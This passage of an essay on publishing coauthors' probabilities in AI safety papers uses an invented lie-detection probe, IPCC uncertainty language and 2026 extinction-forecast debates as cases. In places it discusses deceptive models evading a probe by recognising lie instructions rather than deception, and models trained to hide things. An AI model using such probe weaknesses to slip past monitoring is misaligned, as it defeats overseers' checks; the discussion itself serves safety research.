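If the majority decides which dissent is fringe, it judges whether its own critics deserve a hearing, and it might dismiss an author who gives a probability of 0.02 when her colleagues give 0.30 to 0.60. Printing her probability gives her some protection, because events will eventually provide evidence for or against it, whatever her colleagues think. If an author prints 0.02 in paper after paper and keeps being wrong, readers will be able to see that record.

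Dang takes capture most seriously, where rich or powerful interests, such as the tobacco industry, could use a minority report to cast doubt on sound research. Her main safeguard is to require dissenters to sign. In the 1997 report, the signatures let readers look for possible motives, but not tell whether those motives influenced the dissent. Sullivan was a radiologist, and a suspicious reader might think that radiologists have something to gain from more screening. But the panel also included Laurie Fajardo, a professor of radiology, who did not sign the dissent.

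Readers can't tell from the signatures why Sullivan and Zern changed their minds. AP's *Panel undecided on value of mammograms in 40s* reported that Richard Klausner, the director of the National Cancer Institute, publicly disagreed with the panel on the day it announced its conclusions. CancerNetwork described passionate criticism from cancer specialists. Sullivan and Zern may have given way to this pressure or used the extra weeks to think, but either way, readers can judge the reasons they gave.

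Signing creates a different problem when the pressure comes from inside the team. Many AI safety researchers work for the company whose model or method they are testing, and a junior author may not want her manager to read that she gives their project a one in fifty chance of success. DeepMind's alignment team avoided this by publishing its members' opinions anonymously. An editor could instead withhold the names until the forecast resolves, and readers could then score each author. Until then, readers couldn't check who had an interest in the answer, and the manager of a five-person team might still guess who gave which forecast.

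### Why scientists might report probabilities at all

The argument for printing probabilities is older than Dang's argument for printing reasons, and it came from a dispute about whether scientists can keep their values out of their conclusions. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that they can't, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted far more confidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

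Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such a judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses. He thought they should assign probabilities to them and leave the decisions to whoever has to act. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The probability that the batch is safe might be high enough to give it to pet monkeys but too low to give it to children.

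As with installing the probe, the threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose the harm from using a contaminated batch of vaccine is nine times the benefit of using a safe one when the vaccine is for monkeys, and 999 times when it is for children. The probability that the batch is safe must then be at least 0.9 for monkeys and 0.999 for children, so a probability of 0.99 is high enough only for the monkeys. A scientist who reports that she "accepts" the batch as safe has in effect chosen one of these uses for her readers, which she could avoid by reporting 0.99.

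One developer might want a lie-detection probe as an inexpensive extra check on a customer-service chatbot, while another might want to rely on it before giving an agent access to important systems. If the paper gives a probability that the probe works, each developer can apply their own threshold.

Jeffrey presented his proposal as the consequence of Rudner's argument, not as a fully satisfactory position, and he noted that many statisticians of the time thought there was often no reasonable basis for any numerical probability. His argument also doesn't settle whose probability a paper should contain, since a single figure for the whole team would be consistent with it. The case for printing all five probabilities therefore also depends on Horton's evidence that coauthors disagree and Dang's argument that readers lose something when a group hides its disagreement.

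Rudner had anticipated the proposal. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, namely that its probability is p. She therefore has to decide whether she has enough evidence for that second hypothesis, which again requires a value judgement. One possible answer is that a person can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a claim about her own confidence. But this only defends having a credence. To publish one, an author also has to decide when to stop checking and how to express what she believes.

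Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument. She tries to repair it by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate their results, and by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. The form matters because a person's belief may not fit the scale on which she has to report it. Suppose the most pessimistic probe author feels that anything from 0.01 to 0.05 would be reasonable, but has to give the journal one number. She has a reason to write 0.01 if she most fears that developers will rely on a useless probe, and 0.05 if she most fears that they will abandon a useful one. Her choice would determine whether a developer whose threshold is 0.03 uses the probe.

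So Jeffrey can't remove values from the report altogether. They also affect which claim the team forecasts, since someone had to choose the 80% threshold. But values have much less room to influence readers when an author chooses between 0.01 and 0.05 than when she chooses between "promising" and "unlikely to work". She can reduce that influence further by printing the range and explaining her choice of a number within it.

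### What the author at 0.02 could write

Here is an invented statement for the invented paper:

> I agree with every number in our results, but I put 0.02 on our probe catching at least 80% of planted deceptive answers, with no more than 1% false alarms, on a new model family within 12 months. We planted the answers in our test by telling the model to lie, and I suspect the probe has learned to recognise the instruction. I expect the next test to use models trained to hide something, and I guess the probe will do little better than chance on those. If it caught 60% of the lies in even one such model, I would raise my probability to about 0.25.

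The average of the five authors' probabilities is 0.364. Five authors who gave 0.34, 0.35, 0.36, 0.38 and 0.39 would have the same average but would hardly disagree. Without the author at 0.02, the average would be 0.45. Suppose a developer should install the probe if its chance of success is above 0.1. The average is well over this threshold, and so are four of the five probabilities. Only the author at 0.02 is below it, and the developer can see from her reasons what would have to be true for her to be right.

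Her statement also reveals a possible misunderstanding. She expects the next test to use models trained to hide something, while the author who gave 0.60 may be assuming that the testers will again tell a model to lie. If so, the two may agree about the probe and disagree only about what the test will be. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where some staff forecast a different threshold from the one the company meant. The team could then replace its forecast with a separate one for each kind of lie, and a developer could use whichever was closer to the danger that concerned them.

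If the author who gave 0.60 meant the same test, the disagreement is real. The team can learn more about it before the 12 months are up by training a current model to hide something and running the probe on it.

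## The case for one group statement in calibrated words

A developer who reads five probabilities and a dissent still has to decide what to conclude from them. On a different view, the authors should decide this themselves, since they know the experiment best, and publish one statement in words with fixed numerical ranges. The most junior author then doesn't have to publish a probability of 0.02 under her own name, and readers can compare "likely" in one paper with "likely" in another.

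For a group statement to work, people who disagree need an honest way to sign the same sentence and a vocabulary for writing it. Majority voting might let them sign honestly, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has been refining a vocabulary since about 2000.

### Voting on what to assert

Bright and colleagues base their majority-vote rule on the difference between what a research group believes and what it writes. They treat a paper as a set of logically connected claims. These claims need not express any belief the group formed together, since one or two members often write the paper for everyone.

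Scientists already say they should judge a claim by the arguments for it, whoever makes it, so the rule gives each coauthor one vote, even an undergraduate. An expert on probes gets no extra votes, because she should be able to explain to her colleagues why she is right. The vote can be hypothetical. Authors would discuss the paper as they do now, then check that a majority supports each claim in the finished text, perhaps by circulating a list of the claims.

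But majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three authors, Ada, Ben and Chloe, agree that their probe will work on the next model family if and only if two things are true. The probe must detect deception itself, not just the instruction to deceive, and the new family must represent deception in much the same way as the models they tested. They vote as follows.

| | The probe detects deception itself | The new family is similar | The probe will work |
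|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for success and denies that the probe will succeed. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can prevent such contradictions for every possible set of opinions if it treats all voters and all claims equally and must decide every claim.

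If the team voted only on the two conditions and derived the conclusion, the paper would predict success, which Ben and Chloe both reject. If the team voted only on the conclusion, the paper would predict failure, although a majority rejects each reason for expecting failure. Bright and colleagues doubt that real papers divide neatly enough into reasons and conclusions for either approach to work as a general rule. They also consider including only claims that win more than a simple majority, but a paper could then assert several claims and omit one that follows from them. Only requiring unanimity always prevents this, and they reject that requirement.

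They keep majority voting but prevent contradictions by allowing it only when every inconsistent set of claims includes two that no single author holds together. In the example, the inconsistent set contains both conditions, the shared rule linking them to success, and "the probe won't work". Ada accepts both conditions. Ben thinks the probe detects deception but won't work, and Chloe thinks the new family is similar but the probe won't work. All three accept the shared rule, so for every pair of claims, at least one author holds both, and the example doesn't meet the restriction.

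If Chloe came to doubt that the new family was similar, nobody would think both that it was similar and that the probe would fail. The majority would then say, consistently, that the probe detects deception, that the new family is different and that the probe won't work. Bright and colleagues say that a team that doesn't meet this restriction may publish only if its majority views happen to be consistent and include everything that follows from them.

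That would be a lot for the probe team to give up, since its members agree on the 91%. The team could drop the forecast from its list of claims and publish the rest, but then readers would not learn about the disagreement. Bright and colleagues argue that majority voting fits the norms scientists endorse. They don't claim to have shown that it makes papers more accurate, and they leave open whether those norms are the best ones for finding the truth.

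### How the IPCC chooses its words

Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out the IPCC's method in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. They advise authors to decide where they may need to describe a range of views and where they need a collective one, and to agree on a balanced process for reaching it, before they argue about any particular finding. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an individual assessment of the uncertainty before the group discusses it.

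The authors then rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent, high-quality lines of evidence are consistent. The authors separately rate agreement as low, medium or high.

The authors use these ratings to judge whether their confidence in the finding is very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams could assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings, though confidence should generally rise with evidence and agreement. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level. The note also says readers should not interpret confidence as a probability.

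IPCC authors add a likelihood term only if they can support a probability with statistics, models or expert judgement, and they should have high or very high confidence in it. The table lists the likelihood terms and shows which of the probe team's five credences fall in each range.

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Probe authors' credences in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | none |
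| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | none |
| Very likely | 90–100% | none |
| Likely | 66–100% | none |
| More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% | 0.60 |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 0.02, 0.30 |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 0.02 |
| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% | 0.02 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | none |

*Additional terms from the previous assessment, which authors may use when appropriate.

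The ranges overlap, so "likely" covers everything that "very likely" does, and the note calls their boundaries "fuzzy". Authors shouldn't use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. When they have enough information, the note recommends a full probability distribution or a range such as 90–95% over a word. They should also write a "traceable account" of every key finding, describing the evidence and how they judged it.

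The IPCC left this guidance unchanged for its Sixth Assessment Report so that readers could compare that report with the Fifth. One of the Sixth Assessment's volumes, *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, refers to a single "AR5 and AR6 framework". The presentation changed, with a diagram in the physical science volume that takes readers through the steps in order. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, which compares the two assessments' summaries of the physical science, the drafting author Piers Forster said that the newer summary had fewer numbers because its authors wanted to keep it short.

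### The probe team's forecast in IPCC terms

The probe team has one experiment and widely differing credences. If it followed the guidance strictly, it would give neither a confidence level nor a likelihood, and might write:

> The probe caught 91% of planted deceptive answers on the models we tested. It may catch at least 80%, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, on a new model family within 12 months (limited evidence, low agreement).

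This is better than "promising". It includes a resolution criterion, and readers learn that the evidence is thin and that people disagree. But a developer can't compare "limited evidence, low agreement" with the cost of installing the probe.

Suppose the team relaxes the rule about confidence and treats its five credences as expert judgement. Three of them are between 33% and 66%, so a majority would vote for "about as likely as not". A developer who should install the probe if its chance of success is above 10% can act on that, but one whose threshold is 50% can't, because the range includes values above and below 50%. Neither developer can tell that one author thinks success is extremely unlikely, or why.

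Voting on IPCC terms can also produce the contradiction that Ada, Ben and Chloe ran into. The five authors would agree by three votes to two that the probability of success is between 33% and 66%. They would also agree, by the same margin, that the probe is more likely than not to fall short, which puts the probability of success below 50%. Together, these claims imply a probability of at least 33% but below 50%, which the team would reject by four votes to one because only the author at 0.40 believes it. To avoid this, the team would have to decide beforehand to vote on a single set of non-overlapping ranges.

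Fixed ranges let readers check a whole field's record. Of all the claims that research teams call "likely", at least about two thirds should come true. The check detects overconfidence better than excessive caution, because "likely" extends to 100% and would still be correct if every one of those claims came true. Nobody can check Anthropic's risk ratings this way, because they have no published ranges.

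### The ice sheets in the 2007 report

The best-known criticism of the IPCC's approach concerns sea level. The *Summary for Policymakers* for the physical-science volume of its Fourth Assessment (2007) included a table of projected sea-level rise from the end of the twentieth century to the 2090s. The range was 18 to 38 cm for the lowest of six emissions scenarios and 26 to 59 cm for the highest. According to the column heading, these ranges excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

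Some glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently sped up in ways that existing models couldn't reproduce. The projections assumed this extra flow would continue at the rate observed from 1993 to 2003. A few lines below the table, the IPCC wrote that if the flow increased in proportion to warming, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 10 to 20 cm. It added that it could not exclude larger values and that there was "no consensus on their magnitude".

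Dang used this projection to show what consensus can hide, but her account of it is not quite right. The ranges included ice flow at its recent rate and left out only a further increase in that rate. The ranges are also for the 2090s, so sea level can't have exceeded them yet, though it may be rising faster than the models projected.

Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the IPCC's emphasis on consensus draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then anchor on the published numbers. West Antarctica holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. Yet the new report's upper limit for sea-level rise this century was lower than the previous report's, as they pointed out in excerpts printed by Grist. The published uncertainty had become smaller just after scientists learned that their models were missing something important.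 Oppenheimer and colleagues thought the IPCC could have supplemented the models with observations or experts' probabilities.

The chapter behind the summary, in IPCC (2007), gives a less troubling reason for part of the change. The previous report would have had similar ranges if it had treated the uncertainties in the same way. The chapter also says that its authors could not tell how likely sea level was to end up within their ranges, partly because they did not know how far to trust their methods for land ice.

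Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the working group responsible for the report, and her colleagues rejected the criticism in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008). They called several of the critics' statements misleading and pointed to the summary's written caveats. In *Response* (2008), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues replied that people often ignore caveats about a number in a prominent table. They noted that public discussion frequently cited 59 cm as the maximum without qualification.

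The IPCC did disclose the missing ice flow, but Oppenheimer and colleagues have the stronger argument about where it did so. It is harder to establish whether the drive for consensus was to blame. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) conducted interviews and studied IPCC documents for *The rapid disintegration of projections*. They concluded that new observations had made the IPCC's authors less certain, but that the way the IPCC chose and organised its writing teams had also made it harder to produce a projection.

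*On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reprinted much of the study's conclusion. None of the people interviewed about the case mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. Oppenheimer co-wrote both the criticism and the study, so he had little reason to exaggerate or understate such pressure to suit the IPCC. The extracts also describe other IPCC authors, who had disagreed about how much warming would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide and had published the whole range of plausible results with probabilities. The sea-level authors could have done something similar and said openly that they had no consensus.

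### Keeping the worst case in view

The 2010 guidance encourages authors to describe unlikely outcomes with large consequences, and to put numbers on them when possible. The IPCC did more of this for sea level in its later summaries. In the Fifth Assessment, in 2013, it said that only a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level well above the likely range this century. It had medium confidence that such a collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre.

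In 2021, the Sixth Assessment gave a likely range of about 0.6 to 1.0 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under very high emissions. It also said that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, and labelled that projection "low confidence". A chart in the summary showed the higher outcome as a dashed line beside the likely ranges, so readers could see both the panel's main projection and a much worse possibility that the panel didn't understand well enough to give a probability.

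Most low-confidence findings don't get this treatment. They were fairly common in the chapters of the IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans and ice but almost absent from its summary. Authors said in interviews that space was short and that governments might ask why the panel was telling them things it had little confidence in. The 2010 guidance supports some of this filtering, since it reserves low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern".

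The probe team could follow the IPCC's 2021 approach to sea level and write, next to the 91%, that it can't rule out detection close to chance on models trained to hide something (low confidence). The team's statement would then include the most pessimistic author's main worry without naming her or adding a separate dissent. Readers still wouldn't know that she expects detection to be close to chance on such models.

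### How consistently IPCC authors use the terms

IPCC authors interpret the IPCC's calibrated terms differently. Some use "very likely" and "very high confidence" both to say how strongly they believe a finding. Others use "very likely" only to report what a statistical analysis or a set of models produced, and "confidence" to say how much they trust it. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, argues that the IPCC's likelihoods can't all be read as the frequencies of classical statistics, or all as credences.

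An AI safety paper could easily have the same problem. If the probe team wrote that its detection rate was "extremely likely" to be between 88% and 94%, a statistician might think the team was restating its 95% confidence interval. Another reader might think the team was 95% sure after allowing for every source of error, including bugs like the one Cooney and colleagues found.

IPCC authors also differ over how to turn ratings of evidence and agreement into a confidence level. In interviews with 14 people involved in the panel's 2019 reports, most described this step as a more or less fixed translation. Two thought that stating a confidence level also meant taking personal responsibility for the judgement, while rating the evidence only meant describing the literature.

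Habit and lack of time also affect how authors use calibrated terms. In the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, 71% of the likelihood terms were in one chapter, whose team included 42% of the report's authors with a background in the panel's physical-science group. Some authors used "likely" in its everyday sense by mistake, and some teams added the uncertainty terms only after writing their sections. Authors blamed lack of time more than anything else, and several wanted practice examples or an outside editor to check the wording.

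These people had training sessions, a common guidance note and review editors. A machine-learning team finishing a paper for a conference deadline would have none of these unless the conference provided them.

### From hundreds of authors to eight

IPCC authors review literature written mostly by other people, so they can check whether independent groups have reached the same result. Eight authors reporting one experiment share data, code and mistakes, so even if all eight agree that their method will work, they have only one line of evidence. They would have to rate agreement across all the relevant research, including work by others, and report their own disagreements separately.

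The evidence scale would also be less informative. Most new methods have been tested in only one or two experiments, so an honest team would nearly always rate its evidence as limited. Readers could use that label to tell new methods from established ones, but not to choose between two new ones.

A team of eight can also tie when it votes. Suppose six authors think their probe detects deception itself, and six think the next model family will be similar, but only four think both. The team would assert both conditions for success, each by six votes to two, but make no claim about success, because that vote would tie four to four. Under Bright and colleagues' rule, the team should not publish this, because success follows from the claims it does make. With only two authors, a majority requires both, so either can block any claim.

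Other parts of the IPCC's method suit a small team well. Eight people can agree on a process before they see the results, write down their own estimates before discussing them, explain how they reached the shared wording, and report their worst case beside their main result. They can also define their terms in a footnote, though Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers may interpret the same term differently depending on how serious the outcome is.

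Calibrated words spare IPCC authors from stating a precise probability for each of thousands of findings. An AI safety paper may make only one or two usefulness claims. A team that followed the IPCC's advice would have eight written estimates for each claim before it chose a word, and could print them in one line.

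## The case for leaving authors' probabilities out

A team could print eight estimates in one line with almost no effort, but sceptics object that this could mislead readers, because the numbers may be based only on the authors' hunches. Most of these sceptics are writing about whether AI will cause human extinction, a much bigger question than whether a probe will work. Some of their arguments are weaker when applied to a claim that someone can test within a year.

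### Numbers without a method

The most detailed version of the first argument is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They think a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can reason from similar past events, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. She can reason from a trusted theory of how the world works. Or she can offer her own judgement, which produces what Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

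Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. For extinction caused by AI, there are no similar past events and no such theory, so forecasters have only their judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and a quarter of the experts gave 12% or more. The median among superforecasters, who are trained in forecasting, was 0.38%.

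A forecaster who can't explain her number might ask people to trust her record instead. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%. Reporting p when the truth is q adds (p − q)² to the expected Brier score. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only one event in a hundred has a probability below 1%, and the average extra penalty on those events is 0.01²/3. Across all events, the second forecaster's score is therefore worse by only

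0.01 × 0.01² / 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

Chance makes scores vary by far more than this, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell the two forecasters apart. That estimate assumes the two forecast different events. If both answered the same questions, much of the chance variation would cancel out and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough, but no AI researcher will make that many either.

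The probe team's forecasts are much easier to tell apart. Suppose methods like theirs succeed 30% of the time, independently of one another, and one author always gives 0.30 while another always gives 0.02. After 30 forecasts, which would take six years at five a year, the first author has about a 97% chance of having the better total score. The team can also draw on some similar cases, such as Cooney and colleagues' tests of four lie detectors, though it has no theory comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts.

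Narayanan and Kapoor accept this distinction. They call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful", and think that someone who has predicted milestones well will probably do so again. But they warn that making a claim easy to check can make it less important. They agreed with the forecasting site Metaculus's 96% chance of human–machine intelligence parity before 2040, but didn't think it mattered much for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The probe team has the same problem. Anyone can check whether the probe catches 80% of planted deceptive answers, but a developer wants to know how well it catches lies that weren't planted.

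They do not ask forecasters to stop publishing either, but they want forecasts to come with an explanation of the process and evidence behind them. They tell policymakers to ignore surveys that only present researchers' combined numbers. A line of eight bare probabilities would not meet this standard, but a paragraph like the one from the author who gave 0.02 might. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a product manager at Metaculus replied that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. This defends the probe forecast well, but it is a much weaker defence of an extinction forecast, because nobody would be alive to score it if extinction happened.

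One of Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns does apply to small research teams. They suspect that people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, which could push up the whole group's estimates. People who think probes can work are also more likely to build them. All five authors' credences could be too high for this reason, and comparing them with one another wouldn't reveal the bias.

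### What an expert's percentage implies

The second argument is that people assume an expert's number comes from a calculation. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team and co-signed the internal review of its 2025 sabotage report, publicly agreed. Maxwell (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

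Hubinger's sentence changed quickly as other people repeated it. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), kept "more than" but left out "personally". Maxwell's headline left out "greater than", and her summary added the condition "without proper safeguards". Chen's headline, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (2026), attributed Hubinger's number to Coxon and moved the date to 2030, probably by combining the two men's posts. Briefly News' *Shut It Down* (2026) described Hubinger as a former employee. Even Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then restated it as a forecast for 2030.

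Someone could just as easily turn one author's 0.02 in the probe paper into "researchers give lie detector a 2% chance of working", leaving out the other four authors, the 80% threshold and the new model family.

But warnings without numbers also change when others report them. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, said he saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he wrote that "most people could die" if humanity lost control of superintelligence. The headline of Chivers' *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) presented his remarks as support for a warning about extinction.

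Axios reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, and that Hubinger's reply made the warning far more explosive. It attributed the alarm partly to a difference in how people use numbers. Inside an AI lab, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Many people saw the post as either a communications blunder or fear marketing before Anthropic's stock market listing. A month later, Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, still described such warnings as potential advertising. Readers could be just as suspicious when a company's employees give their own safety method a 60% chance of success.

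Critics objected to the number itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepted that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs. But he thought that a public figure of 10% from an alignment lead implied expertise and evidence that didn't exist, and that people could warn the public without one. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) was more worried about fear. In *The contagion of fear*, he recalled telling a room full of students, as a prank, that a computer virus was spreading, and then being unable to stop the panic. Cantrill argued, in a passage that Coelho Mollo (2026) shared on Mastodon, that fear from experts spreads much more readily than any evidence that follows. His story shows that an alarm can be hard to withdraw, but he knew his alarm was false, while Hubinger was saying what he believed.

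Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, thinks most people expect a probability to come from a well-understood procedure, as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery do. People who defend reporting authors' probabilities often reply that a probability is only a report of someone's own uncertainty. Valentine thinks this is true within his own subculture, but that most people don't hear it that way. If a financial adviser said a portfolio had a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admitted to guessing, the client would be angry, even if the adviser had sincerely believed the number.

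This argument applies whether or not the forecast is testable. It may be stronger for a research paper than for a post on X, because papers are full of measurements, and a reader who finds "91%" and "60%" in the same abstract could easily think the team measured both. Valentine argues from everyday experience, not from experiments on how people interpret precise figures, but the risk seems real enough to keep credences out of the abstract.

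Valentine suggests four alternatives and gives the drawbacks of most of them. An expert can explain that no good model exists before giving a number, but people who quote the number tend to drop the explanation. She can say "a small but serious chance", which leaves out her estimate. She can cite a survey of other researchers, which doesn't reveal her own view. Or she can give no probability and say only that the risk is far too high, which he thinks conveys hardly anything. For the probe team, the first alternative is the most practical, because a paper has room for the explanation and the authors can put it in the same sentence as the number.

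### Narrow rules of evidence

One reason to keep credences out of scientific papers would apply even if every reader understood them. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court. A court ignores some information that might help, such as rumours about where the defendant was, because rules that admitted it would be easy to abuse. Science also has conservative rules about evidence, because people have biases and conflicts of interest, and it is easier to check whether a researcher registered her plan in advance than whether she is honest.

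These rules make science slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the planet, and scientists reached nothing like a consensus for roughly another eighty years. But the rules also let people who start with very different beliefs agree on what the evidence shows.

Bayes' rule makes the division clearer. It says that

odds after the experiment = odds before × likelihood ratio,

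where the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose two authors agree that their result is three times as probable if the probe detects deception itself. One began with odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. The other began at 1 to 9 and ends at 3 to 9, or 0.25. On a strict view, the paper should report the evidence for the ratio, which they agree on, and leave readers to supply their own starting odds. A reader who updates on the experiment and then moves towards the authors' final probabilities would partly be counting the experiment twice.

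But coauthors don't always agree on the ratio. The author who gave a probability of 0.02 thinks the ratio is close to 1 because she suspects the probe responds to the instruction to lie. If it does, it could have caught 91% of the planted answers whether or not it detects deception itself. Her reason is a criticism of the experiment, so it belongs in the paper even under strict rules, which would exclude only her probability.

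Cotra has more sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor than most people who share her concerns about AI do. She fears that loosening the link between science and policy would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than good AI regulation. But she strongly disagrees with them about the risk, and thinks science's conservative rules "have a serious chance of getting us killed" because AI is changing faster than researchers can study it. Her example is a randomised trial by METR in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow down experienced software developers. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, developers dropped out or changed what they worked on because they feared having to do their normal tasks without AI.

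She still thinks a scientific consensus on AI risk could form in time. She expects researchers to reach it partly by seeing whose predictions turn out to be more accurate, and for that they need to write their predictions down somewhere.

### Whether authors must believe their conclusions

If a paper's conclusion already reported what its authors believed, there would be less need to print their credences. Philosophers disagree about whether it should. Dang and Bright (2021), in *Scientific conclusions need not be accurate, justified, or believed by their authors*, argue that it doesn't have to. They imagine a scientist, Zahra, whose careful experiments support a bold hypothesis, while the rest of the literature suggests it is wrong. She doesn't fully believe the hypothesis, but she argues for it in her abstract, her conclusion and her talks. They think she behaved exactly as a scientist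 should, even though later work refutes the hypothesis.

Their real example is William Henry Bragg, who argued from 1907 to 1912 that X-rays consisted of material particles. In 1908 he wrote that this was "almost surely" so if gamma rays were material, and he thought experiments had proved that they were. But in a private letter in 1910 he called his theory only the best model available and said he had no right to claim more. An experiment refuted the theory in 1912. By then his dispute with Charles Barkla had prompted much useful research, and both men later won Nobel Prizes.

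Dang and Bright argue that science needs people to pursue conflicting theories, most of which will be wrong. A scientist who knows how often results at the frontier fail may reasonably doubt her own, and a rule requiring her to believe her conclusions would penalise her for being well informed. They propose that a conclusion should be one the author would be justified in believing if her only evidence were her own properly conducted study and the literature her field expects her to check. The probe team might then be able to write that the probe generalises, even though only one of its five members thinks the probe will probably pass the test. That would depend largely on whether the literature they had to check included Cooney and colleagues' results on models fine-tuned to hide something.

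Buckwalter (2023), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, thinks authors should believe their paper's central claims. He argues that people's beliefs respond to evidence, so published claims are a little more likely to be true if their authors believe them. Authors with doubts can still publish if they weaken the claim until they believe it. Buckwalter reads Bragg's hedges and letter as signs that Bragg accepted this rule. When coauthors disagree, they should weaken the central claim until everyone thinks the evidence supports it. If they can't find such a claim, they should reconsider publishing.

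Neither position requires authors to print credences. Dang and Bright hold that a paper puts forward a claim for other scientists to test, and they treat its authors' private beliefs as a separate matter. But then a developer can't learn from the paper's conclusion whether any of its authors expects the probe to work. Dang and Bright also hold statements aimed at policymakers or the general public to a different standard, and AI safety papers often address both scientists and people who have to act. Hollinsworth and colleagues, for example, "strongly recommend" that developers use their probes, which goes beyond suggesting a hypothesis for other labs to test.

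Under Buckwalter's rule, the probe team could easily go back to writing "promising", since all five authors believe the description is true. But the rule also allows more exact hedges. One of his examples of a cautious claim is that the chances of our living in a simulation are about 50–50. Each probe author could follow the rule by stating her own probability. Buckwalter also says that learning what researchers believe helps others assess a field.

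### The judgement that stays in the text

The best reply to all three arguments is that even if the number is left out, the hunch still affects the title, the abstract, the talks and which results come first. Hollinsworth and colleagues made a forecast without giving a probability. Like a probability, the word "promising" comes from experts and isn't produced by any method.

A team that took the sceptics seriously would therefore have to remove much more than its probabilities. It might write:

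> The probe caught 91% of planted deceptive answers on the models we tested. We have not tested it on other model families or on models trained to hide something.

This is a good summary, and more useful than "promising". The authors still have to judge which of many untested conditions to mention, and Horton's study suggests they may leave out important ones. But readers can see at once what the team did and didn't test. A team that isn't willing to print its credences should at least write like this. If a paper leaves out the numbers but keeps the enthusiasm, it still has the problem the sceptics raise, and readers have no way to check it.

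### A separate post or an appendix

Authors could also keep the paper to what they measured and publish their credences elsewhere. Cotra's separate post on Anthropic's acceleration threshold is one precedent. Another is the "loss of confidence" project in psychology, cited by Buckwalter, which lets researchers declare publicly that they no longer believe one of their earlier findings while leaving the original paper unchanged.

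In a separate post, each author can explain her number and easily update it. But if posts are optional, perhaps only the most enthusiastic author will write one, and readers of the paper may never find it. Hubinger's estimate was also in a separate post, as a personal view outside any company report, but people still misquoted it or treated it as Anthropic's marketing.

An appendix would solve some of these problems. It would have the same date as the results, every author could contribute to it, and its heading could label the numbers as judgements, not measurements. Each author would explain in a sentence or two how she reached her figure, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor ask of forecasters. Someone could still quote "60%" without the explanation, but they would have to find it in the appendix, because the abstract would contain only the 91%.

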